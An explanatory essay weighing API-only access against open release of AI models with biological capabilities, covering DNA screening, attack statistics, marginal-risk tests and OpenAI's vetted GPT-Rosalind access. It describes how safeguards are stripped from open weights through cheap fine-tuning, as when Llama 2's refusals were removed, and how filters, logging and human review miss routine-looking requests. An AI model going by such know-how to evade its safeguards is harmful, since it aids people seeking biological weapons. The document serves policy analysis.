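# Open-weight AI models and biosecurity: should high-risk models be available only through an API?

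## Open weights, API access and synthetic DNA

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. Several leading developers publish general-purpose models this way, and most specialised AI tools for biology are open too. A model that helps a student with a laboratory protocol might also help someone who wants to cause harm. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want developers to keep the riskiest models on their own machines and let people use them only through an API, which carries users' requests to the model and returns its answers. Others think that open release does more good than harm, or that the companies that sell synthetic DNA are best placed to stop biological weapons.

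### Weights, APIs and the steps between them

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone who downloads the finished weights pays none of that. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material. A clinic might do this to get better medical notes, and speakers of a minority language might do it so that the model handles their language properly. But fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Safeguards include refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, monitoring of users, and the removal of hazardous material from the training data.

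With access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can read requests, block answers, keep logs, close accounts, and fix a fault for every user at once. It can do none of this to a copy running on someone else's machine. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing the weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a saved or reposted copy.

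A developer that runs a model only on its own machines decides who uses it and how much, but loses that control once it publishes the weights. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot still planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, which would let other organisations host and modify K3 themselves.

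People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference matters less for biosecurity than for software licensing, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

Bengio and colleagues list several levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed model, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. A developer can give more access by offering a model through one particular app, through an API that other software can call (Anthropic's Claude 4), or through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model without receiving its weights (OpenAI's GPT-5). The developer can also release the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4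 and DeepSeek did with R1. The most open models also come with their training data and code, with or without restrictions on their use.

A provider can also treat users differently. Under managed access, which providers usually give through an API, access depends on who the user is and how risky the model is. Google DeepMind, for instance, restricts AlphaProteo, a protein-design tool, to selected researchers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier to represent how the type of access changes the harm a model enables. Public API access is set at 1, gated access is below 1, and open weights can be above 1 because people can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safety layers. This order is plausible, but the paper describes the sizes of the multipliers in its cyberattack example as its authors' own assumptions, chosen for illustration.

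On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models and was about three months behind the best closed models, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Amazon Ergo, whose weights had come out two days earlier, led the American open-weight models. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other leading open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4, Muse Spark Open, Inkling 2 Small and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

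### Language models and biological AI tools

Biosecurity concerns extend beyond chatbots and the agents built on them to biological AI tools. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from text, while biological AI tools learn from biological data and use it to predict or design things such as proteins. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, called the tools that design "biological design tools" and argued that their risks differ from those of language models. Language models would mostly help more people do what experts can already do, whereas design tools would mostly help experts do what nobody could do before, including making pathogens worse than any in nature.

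Sandbrink argues that a chatbot would lower the barrier to making biological weapons even though much of the information is already online. People using a search engine have to find and combine that information themselves, whereas a language model can draw on many sources at once, explain them at the reader's level, and raise problems the reader did not know to ask about. It can also help work out why an experiment failed. Sandbrink's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but still got stuck at points where, Sandbrink suggests, an AI laboratory assistant might have helped. This is speculative, and Sandbrink grants that the cult failed for other reasons too. A chatbot may also do little to build the muscle memory needed for tasks such as using a pipette.

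Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with AI than without it. In 2023, Sandbrink described the risks from both kinds of model as still largely speculative. Bengio and colleagues wrote about much stronger models in February 2026, and they still called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed.

Biological AI tools require more expertise, and having access to one is far from being able to do something with it. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Before 2020, working out a single shape took months or years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million. The article's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little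 sense of the results.

That gap is shrinking, though. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for a user who types in plain language. How much this helps a novice is unclear, because few people have studied it. Sandbrink had expected the two kinds of model to converge, and thought that together they could let many more people reach the higher ceiling. The distinction still helps work out who gains what from which model, but a policy that assesses each model alone could miss what an agent can do with several.

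Developers already keep the most capable language models behind APIs, whereas most biological AI tools are open-weight. An API-only rule for high-risk models would therefore mostly preserve current practice for language models but overturn it for biological tools.

### Ordering DNA

A biological attack involves four broad stages: knowledge, materials, production and delivery. Language models mainly affect the knowledge stage. Synthetic DNA is a material, and making it is the first step in turning a digital design into something physical.

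Scientists have been able to order custom DNA since the early 2000s. The customer sends a company a sequence, which is a string of letters, and the company makes the matching molecule and ships it. Vaccine developers and basic research laboratories rely on this service. In 2017 a team that meant no harm showed that a laboratory could build an entire virus from made-to-order DNA. The virus was harmless to humans, and the DNA cost about $100,000.

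In synthesis screening, DNA suppliers check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Sandbrink wanted governments to make screening compulsory, which leading suppliers were already doing voluntarily at the time. Screening is attractive because it does not depend on which AI model, if any, the customer used.

### A short record of attacks

Very few people have attacked anyone with a biological weapon, though the number depends on what is counted. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been "less than a couple dozen" bioattacks in history. The review article *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and 24 biocrimes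 from 1990 to 2015, and notes that many such events were hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 123 events between 1990 and 2020, using a database that includes plans and threats but excludes crimes with no ideological motive.

The death tolls are low on any of these counts. Tin and colleagues found 19 deaths in their 123 biological events, compared with 965 in 434 chemical events. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States caused any deaths, killing five people.

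States have done far more damage. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, including a Japanese attack in China that set off a regional outbreak and killed an estimated 30,000 people. Most of the 18 came before the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and now has 189 member states. The treaty bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological and toxin weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's guide, *Biological Weapons Convention* (UNODA). It has no verification system, a gap that UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised with its members in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

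It is good news that there have been few attacks, but this makes the risk very hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues define expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attempt does. There have been enough cyberattacks to make a rough start on an estimate. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold. Bengio and colleagues point out that some of the missing evidence exists but is classified.

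It is also unclear from the record why attacks are rare, which is the question that matters most for AI. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and almost none of their holders attack anyone, so skill without motive seems to be common and harmless. Nobody knows how many people have the motive and lack only the skill. A model that supplies skill is dangerous if there are a fair number of them, but it changes little if there are hardly any or if something else stops them, such as equipment, money or the difficulty of keeping a team secret. A couple of dozen attacks, or even 123 events, are consistent with either possibility. Batalis made much the same point to Transformer, asking whether knowledge is "the actual barrier".

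Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite studies of chemical and biological terrorism suggesting that an attack that kills ten times as many people is still about a third as likely. If that holds, each tenfold increase in an attack's size roughly triples the expected deaths, and most of the danger comes from catastrophes on a scale that has never occurred. The pattern may not hold for attacks that large. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their estimates for the extreme cases initial guesses and say they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

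Decisions about open weights require an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond existing models, the internet and other tools. This is even harder to estimate because it means comparing outcomes with and without the release when the baseline is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues warn that when marginal risk is used as a test, a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount and still raise the total risk a great deal.

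### Three positions

Supporters of controlled access argue that developers should offer high-risk models only through an API, because a provider that keeps the weights can check who is using a model, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Supporters of open release, including Mozilla, argue that people should be able to own, study and adapt the models they depend on, and many would restrict a release only on good evidence of marginal risk. Others would start with controls on synthetic DNA. They consider the physical order the most dependable checkpoint, because a supplier can examine it no matter which model the customer used.

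## The case for offering high-risk models only through an API

The case for keeping risky models behind an API predates ChatGPT. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described an arrangement in which people use an AI system without ever getting a copy of it. A model's weights are a file that people can copy and pass on, but a developer can keep that file and still let people use the model in certain ways.

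Most earlier debate about risky AI research concerned what to publish and what to withhold. Shevlane argued that withholding works badly for know-how, though it works for medical records, where a hospital can disclose one fact and keep another private. Anyone who knows enough to use a technology well can also misuse it, while people who know too little cannot use it at all. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users who found a substitute online had full use of the model, and the others could not use it.

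Shevlane calls the alternative structured access. It combines controls on how a model is used with controls on how it is modified. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, and they can be built into the software or the procedure for granting access. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. Modification controls stop users from retraining the model to get around these limits. Shevlane compares structured access to the screening of DNA orders.

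The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, brought the idea into biosecurity policy. Its report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts. Many of them considered control over access fundamental, because anyone who has the full model can remove its safeguards. NTI recommended APIs as "a promising approach for many types of models" and said developers should already be adopting them widely. It was more cautious about biological design tools, and wanted more research on which of them need limits, how to verify legitimate users and how much the limits would hinder useful work. The 2023 recommendation therefore supports an API rule more firmly for language models than for these specialised tools. In 2026, NTI proposed access tiers for biological design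 tools.

The narrowest version of the position comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, submitted to a US government agency in March 2024. The Center accepted that open models bring significant benefits, but wanted policy to focus on models that would make it much easier to produce biological threats that could start a pandemic, either by bringing back dangerous viruses that no longer circulate or by creating new threats. It suggested that the government consider narrow export controls for those models.

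### One request, step by step

A user who asks a hosted model why an experiment with a virus keeps failing might be a vaccine researcher or someone who intends harm.

An API provider can check who users are before their questions reach the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares this to the "know your customer" checks that banks make to prevent money laundering, and to US guidance that companies selling synthetic genes should confirm that a buyer belongs to the scientific community. A provider might ask for a government ID, an institutional affiliation and a reason for the work. This keeps out anonymous users and people with no plausible need, but it does much less to stop a qualified person with bad intentions. The man who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons work had been a doctoral student in virology, and might have passed these checks.

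A filter then checks the question and can block an openly dangerous request before the main model processes it. But the filter can check only the wording, and a vaccine laboratory may use the same words, so a stricter setting stops more dangerous requests but also blocks useful research.

If a question gets past the filter, the model may still refuse to answer, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. It can also answer the harmless part of a question and decline the rest, which a simple filter cannot do. These refusals are inconsistent, though, and may weaken from one version of a model to the next.

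A second filter checks the draft answer before the user sees it, to catch hazardous replies to questions that seemed harmless. It helps least when the answer is ordinary science and the danger lies in how the user intends to apply it.

The provider also keeps a log of users' requests. Logging doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it lets the provider connect requests a user makes months apart, and NTI notes that server logs could help trace a biological design back to the user who made it. The log doesn't record what users do outside that company's service.

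An API provider's software can pass suspicious conversations to a human reviewer. A reviewer who knows biology can use context that a filter lacks, such as whether the account belongs to a laboratory that studies the virus in question. But such reviewers are scarce, most of the conversations they see are probably innocent, and a review that takes a week comes too late to stop an answer the model gave in seconds.

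If the reviewer is worried enough, the provider can suspend the account. It can also tighten the rules for all users or withdraw a capability, an advantage that Shevlane stresses. However, the user keeps whatever they have already learned.

Each of these checks misses some dangerous requests, so providers use several together. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, uses the familiar image of slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If five checks each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in 100,000. The real rate must be higher, because a request that looks like routine research will look routine to the filter, the model and the reviewer alike. Nobody outside the companies is in a good position to say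 how much higher.

### The argument as a set of premises

The argument for an API-only rule goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI models give real uplift to people who want to make biological weapons, or soon will.
2. Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's monitoring and filtering, and its power to cut users off.
3. Nobody can undo the publication.
4. The developer therefore has to decide before any harm is visible, and should keep such a model behind an API.

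The claim about uplift is the least settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had weaker evidence in 2024. In the small trials available then, people with a language model did not plan attacks significantly better than people with a search engine, although in OpenAI's trial the experts who had GPT-4 gave more accurate answers on all five measures. The Center still told the government to plan for more capable models. That is reasonable, since the argument only requires that at least one model provide substantial uplift. The argument therefore gives no reason to restrict models that don't, which may be most of them.

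Hardly anyone disputes that a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. Refusals trained into the model remain in the published copy, but the Johns Hopkins Center cites MIT researchers who removed some of them from Meta's Llama 2 with about $200 of computing. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can also filter and log requests, which probably covers many casual users but misses anyone who runs a private copy. Shevlane considered ways to lock a model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, and judged the whole approach "an uphill struggle".

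The argument depends mostly on the fact that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. A developer that starts with an API can still publish the weights later, and keeping both options has some value when the evidence is poor and likely to improve. Shevlane adds that a technology's effects depend on things that change after release, such as which other tools exist. The arrival of agents that can run biological tools is one such change.

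Restricting a model to an API protects very little when people can already download one that is just as capable. Zhang reports a test that OpenAI ran before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. An API-only rule therefore has to cover models that are more capable than any open model, and it delays access only until an open model catches up.

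A decision made before any harm appears has to rest on tests. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. In the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. These statements support caution, but they also make it hard to write a workable rule. If developers must prove that a model is safe before publishing its weights, and no test can prove that, every strong model will stay closed permanently. The Johns Hopkins proposal partly avoids this problem by specifying which capabilities matter, so developers at least know what to test for.

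The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because they show that publishing a dangerous model is a bad idea but not that an API makes the model safe enough to offer. Some models may be too risky even for an ordinary public API.

### Separate thresholds for separate kinds of access

One option is to ask for stronger evidence for decisions that are harder to reverse. API access, commercial deployment and weight release would then each have its own threshold, replacing the single line between safe and dangerous models.

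Suppose someone finds a serious fault in a model's safeguards a month after launch. If people use the model only through the developer's API, the developer can repair the fault or switch the model off, and the exposure lasts about a month. If other companies have built products on the model, the developer can still act, but a shutdown also hurts the customers who depend on those products. If the weights are public, the exposure lasts as long as anyone finds the model worth running. A worrying test result could therefore rule out releasing a model's weights but still be tolerable for a monitored API. Anterola and colleagues' multiplier for types of access follows the same logic.

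Commercial deployment needs rules of its own because it puts another company between the developer and the user. Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted proposed uses of GPT-3, the model it offered before ChatGPT, into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it wanted to judge case by case. OpenAI would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it was keen to avoid one that would talk about anything. Five years on, OpenAI's own product is such a chatbot. OpenAI loosened its rules over time, and it could have tightened them just as easily.

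The leading companies' safety policies already work a little like this. According to Zhang, they are sets of if-then commitments. If a model crosses a lower threshold, the company may limit it to verified users, and if it crosses a high one, the company may withhold it from the public. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model in this way because of what it could do in cybersecurity.

Deciding where to set the thresholds is the hard part. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical threshold, so for now thresholds have to be defined by a capability, such as giving substantial help with making a pandemic virus. Experts must then judge whether a given model has that capability. Reasonable experts will disagree, and the company that wants to sell the model will usually be among those judging.

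### OpenAI's vetted access for biodefence

OpenAI restricts access to one of its models more tightly than an ordinary API would. On 16 April 2026, it announced GPT‑Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug discovery that only approved organisations can use (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The model's abilities could explain this caution. In a test on unpublished RNA sequences, run with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating new sequences.

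An organisation that wants access goes through a qualification and safety review. It must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. This moves part of the checking from OpenAI to the customer. A university or drug company knows its own staff far better than an AI company could, but OpenAI has to trust the customer to do the checking properly.

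OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends the scheme to people who work on defences against outbreaks and attacks. OpenAI pays for access and gives launch support to developers it trusts, for work such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early and screening DNA orders. It also offers the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. The first users include:

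- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening systems that judge a DNA order by what the sequence would do;
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is examining whether AI can help its scientists pick better candidates for medical countermeasures;
- the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to add the model to a protein-engineering platform;
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development, including for the current Ebola outbreak.

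Fourth Eon uses controlled access to a model to strengthen checks on synthetic DNA, which others would prioritize over controlling access to models. The two approaches compete for political attention more than they conflict in practice.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes a version of GPT-Rosalind made by further training GPT-5.5, the company's flagship general model at the time. OpenAI combined vetting with limits trained into the model, monitoring, review and the power to revoke access. It still included trust-based access among the safeguards for a newer version, GPT-Rosalind-6, whose system card it published on 30 October.

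OpenAI's biodefence programme shows that a company can get a powerful biological model to a national laboratory and a vaccine coalition without publishing the weights. The company's announcement doesn't establish whether the vetting keeps the wrong people out. It names partners and purposes but gives no number of rejected applicants or suspended accounts. It describes what the partners intend to do with the model, and most had barely started.

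### Where API control is weak

Hosted safeguards also fail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes weak trained refusals on one biosecurity test in an early version of OpenAI's latest flagship model, which OpenAI fixed before launch. The full set of production safeguards still blocked every request. Supporters of API access would want a failure to go roughly this way, with other safeguards blocking the requests and the fix covering everyone who would use the hosted model. But a fault has to be found before it can be fixed, and a user who finds one first has no reason to report it. The API still has an advantage over open weights, but the size of that advantage depends on how hard the provider looks for faults.

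Someone could also steal the weights. The thief could then do anything that a person with an open-weight model can do, and the developer may not know. For this reason, Shevlane's version of structured access includes strong cybersecurity. It also limits how many requests each user can make, which makes it harder to build an imitation from the model's answers. The thief of a leading model would probably be a well-equipped state, which would have its own scientists and good reasons to keep the weights to itself. If so, a theft would help novices less than a public release would. But that is a guess about motives, and a single public leak would give everyone the same access as an open release, so keeping a poorly guarded model behind an API mostly delays its release.

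Logging has drawbacks even when nobody misuses the model. A drug company may not want to send unpublished designs to another firm's computers, and a hospital may not want to send patient data. Shevlane says providers can monitor use in ways that preserve privacy, but also lists users' privacy among the problems still to solve. Experts whom NTI interviewed suggested something much broader than a log of requests: a central credential system that could track a person's purchases and behaviour across many suppliers of AI and laboratory services to spot worrying patterns. This system might well catch a plot that no single company could see, but it would also keep a detailed file on thousands of scientists who have done nothing wrong. The case for it is much weaker if only a handful of models are dangerous enough to need it.

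Biologists' more everyday complaint is that models refuse to help them. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological refusals, describes two common approaches: some developers refuse whole areas of biology as a precaution, and others answer freely and risk helping with the worst requests. It argues for refusals aimed at the small part of biology where misuse is a serious danger. A provider can also offer vetted access, relaxing the limits for people it has checked, but some researchers get this access later than others. GPT-Rosalind began with business customers in the United States, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide only on 11 September, five months later. Sponsored access for university laboratories followed on 15 October (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Both delays are long for this field. NTI had warned in 2023 that restrictions could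 fall hardest on researchers in low-income countries, who are also less likely to belong to an institution that a foreign company recognises.

That makes the companies gatekeepers, who decide which scientists deserve access and make money from selling it. Some of NTI's interviewees also thought that compulsory safeguards could benefit larger developers commercially, since smaller firms and universities would struggle to meet them. Shevlane replies that governments can write the rules and leave companies to apply them, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as people assume. People can use the technology but have no say in how others use it, and those who are already powerful often gain most. The wide availability of handcuffs, for example, did not give ordinary people the power to arrest anyone.

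The handcuffs comparison works for products such as employee-monitoring software, which is of little use to the employees. It is less convincing for biology, where a small laboratory that downloads a good protein-design model can do research that it could not do before. Most of the rules that would make gatekeeping accountable are also still missing. OpenAI wrote the criteria for access to GPT-Rosalind and judges the applications itself. Shevlane suggested a shared, independent platform that would host models from many developers and decide on access by common standards. The platform would take the decision away from companies with a commercial interest and help university groups, which often cannot afford to run their own API, but it would also put many of the most sensitive models in one place.

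## The case for releasing weights openly

Supporters of open release object to having a gatekeeper, however well it behaves. A university that has a model's weights, for example, can check the developer's safety claims for itself. In the strongest version of their argument, supporters accept that some future model may be too dangerous to publish. But they say that anyone who wants to restrict a model should show that publishing it would add a real danger to those that already exist. In their view, the evidence on biological weapons has not yet shown this.

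The two sides of the debate over open weights are closer than they sound. They disagree about how to tell whether a model is dangerous, and who has to prove it. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia organised an industry letter defending open weights. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Masnick was unconvinced, and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

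### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for proof into a six-step test of marginal risk, which they based on the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. For biological weapons, it would go roughly like this:

1. Say who the attacker is and what they would do. A lone novice needs different help from a trained virologist or a state programme, so the claim that a model "helps with bioweapons" is too vague to test.
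2. Describe the risk without open models. Attacks have been rare, and much of the relevant science is already in print.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, controls on materials, and criminal law. A good plan is of little use to an attacker if the supplier refuses the order.
4. Show that the open model adds something. This takes a comparison, either with similar people who have only the internet or with people who use a closed model, whose safeguards also fail sometimes.
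5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Governments could make DNA screening compulsory, and open models might help build other defences. Biology is a hard case here, because Covid-19 spread around the world in weeks and vaccines took far longer.
6. State the assumptions, above all about how quickly models will improve.

The test can count against open release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to open image generators, which people use to make sexual images of real people without their consent, they found considerable added risk and few plausible defences. In early 2024, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but this was well before AI agents began breaking into real companies' systems.

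Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), examined whether released weights would help people get hold of a pandemic virus. It identified the threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but did not address the other four steps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that such gaps don't make a study wrong, but do mean that it can't show by itself that open models add to the risk.

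They acknowledge that the test gives no way to weigh added risk against benefits and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of. The second limit matters for biological design tools, which worry people because they might let experts do something new. It is also easy to mistake "nobody has shown an added risk" for "there is no added risk". A government can't wait for a pandemic to appear before responding, as it can with spam or scams.

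### The 2023 argument about evidence

A few months before Kapoor and colleagues published their test, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made a similar demand more bluntly. *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) proposed two principles for any case against open language models. The principle of substitution requires evidence that a model can supply information that people can't easily get elsewhere, such as in textbooks or through a web search. The blocker principle requires evidence that missing information is what holds attackers back. For example, the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

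The blocker principle is sensible but easy to misapply. 1a3orn imagines that knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty of making a weapon, in which case a model can remove only that 0.1%. But difficulties don't add up like this when an attacker has to overcome all of them. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten can work out what to do, and one in a thousand of those can then do it, so one in 10,000 succeeds. A model that gave everyone the knowledge would raise this to one in 1,000, a tenfold increase, even though the practical work is still much harder. The real increase would probably be smaller, since people who can't work out a plan are likely to be worse in the laboratory too.

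1a3orn then followed up every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some led to statements by AI companies, based on data that outsiders couldn't see. One led to Sandbrink's essay, which called the risks speculative. Another led to an experiment in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemics, with no comparison group using a search engine. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of this work, and 1a3orn suspected it was paying for a conclusion it already held.

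The essay concluded that none of this was good evidence for banning powerful open models. That was a little unfair to Seger and colleagues, who had not proposed banning the models available then. As a commenter pointed out, a footnote in their paper says they do not claim existing models are already too risky, only that developers should assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back.

The study by Gopal and colleagues came out while 1a3orn was writing. The researchers, mostly at MIT and SecureBio, recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical virus, which the researchers chose because it would be unlikely to cause a pandemic today. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without, and could also search the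 web. The researchers told them to make their pretended bad intentions obvious, so that the safeguarded version would act like a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would refuse every dangerous request.

The original model almost always refused, and the version without safeguards nearly always tried to help. No participant got all the information they needed, though one came very close. The model also made up references, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards were at release.

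They wanted developers who publish their weights, or fail to secure them, to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it, but they did not ask for a ban. Premiums would rise with a model's biological abilities, so a developer whose model had none would pay little.

The study had no group that used only the internet, so it could not show how much the participants would have found without a model. The researchers had mapped out what an attacker would need to know from online sources and scientific papers, so an expert could clearly find it there. Gopal and colleagues replied to this objection in the paper. Their claim was only that a model makes the information much easier to find and understand, not that people can't get it elsewhere. 1a3orn rewrote their paragraph with "Google search" in place of language models, and observed that few people would accept it as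 a reason to outlaw search engines. 1a3orn also complained that a revised version of the study made a new claim about the altered model without reporting an experiment to support it.

A co-author of the study, who was not speaking for the whole team, then joined the discussion and conceded that a search-engine control, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The co-author also conceded that the study did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models, which would be less like a library and more like a cheap expert tutor. The co-author asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on drug research in the next three to ten years.

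Critics replied that most useful laboratory questions look harmless, so a closed model would answer them too. They also thought that compulsory catastrophe insurance would amount to a ban, because hardly anyone could afford to release a model. The first is a good objection to an API that relies only on filters, but a provider can also consider who is asking and what else they have asked.

Three years later, the criticism of the experiment still holds. The experiment showed that a model without safeguards will answer dangerous questions, which few people doubted, but not whether its answers were any better than the results of a web search. The forecast has held up better, since open models are now far more capable than Llama 2 and the controlled studies that Bengio and colleagues reviewed point towards real uplift. The substitution principle is therefore a much weaker defence of open models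 than it was in 2023, while the question raised by the blocker principle remains unanswered.

### What the US government has said

In 2024 the US government decided not to restrict open-weight models for the time being. An executive order of October 2023 had called for a report on the models, which was prepared by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to which the Johns Hopkins Center had sent its advice. In *Policy Approaches*, NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring in its *Recommendations*, because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate then or that they never would be.

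On biology, NTIA's *Public Safety* stated that no existing model, open or closed, offered uplift over what people could find on the internet. It added that making a pathogen takes expertise and equipment, and that getting a design may not be the hardest step. But it warned that later models might be riskier, especially if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. Models have since improved in this way, so NTIA's own reasoning supports reassessing the risk.

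NTIA described monitoring as collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set in advance, and acting when a model crossed one. The government could respond by restricting physical materials, or by allowing the public to use a model only on its provider's computers. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. It also wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, because restrictions work best before any open model has the ability.

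That lead time is now short, about three months by Raschka's measure. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK government estimate of four to seven months for cyberattack skills. Few governments could gather evidence and pass a rule in that time. If officials choose to monitor, they therefore need to agree on the thresholds and the response beforehand to keep the option of restricting release.

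In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing models, which exempts open-weight ones, according to both Xinhua and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Testing would be voluntary and would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities.

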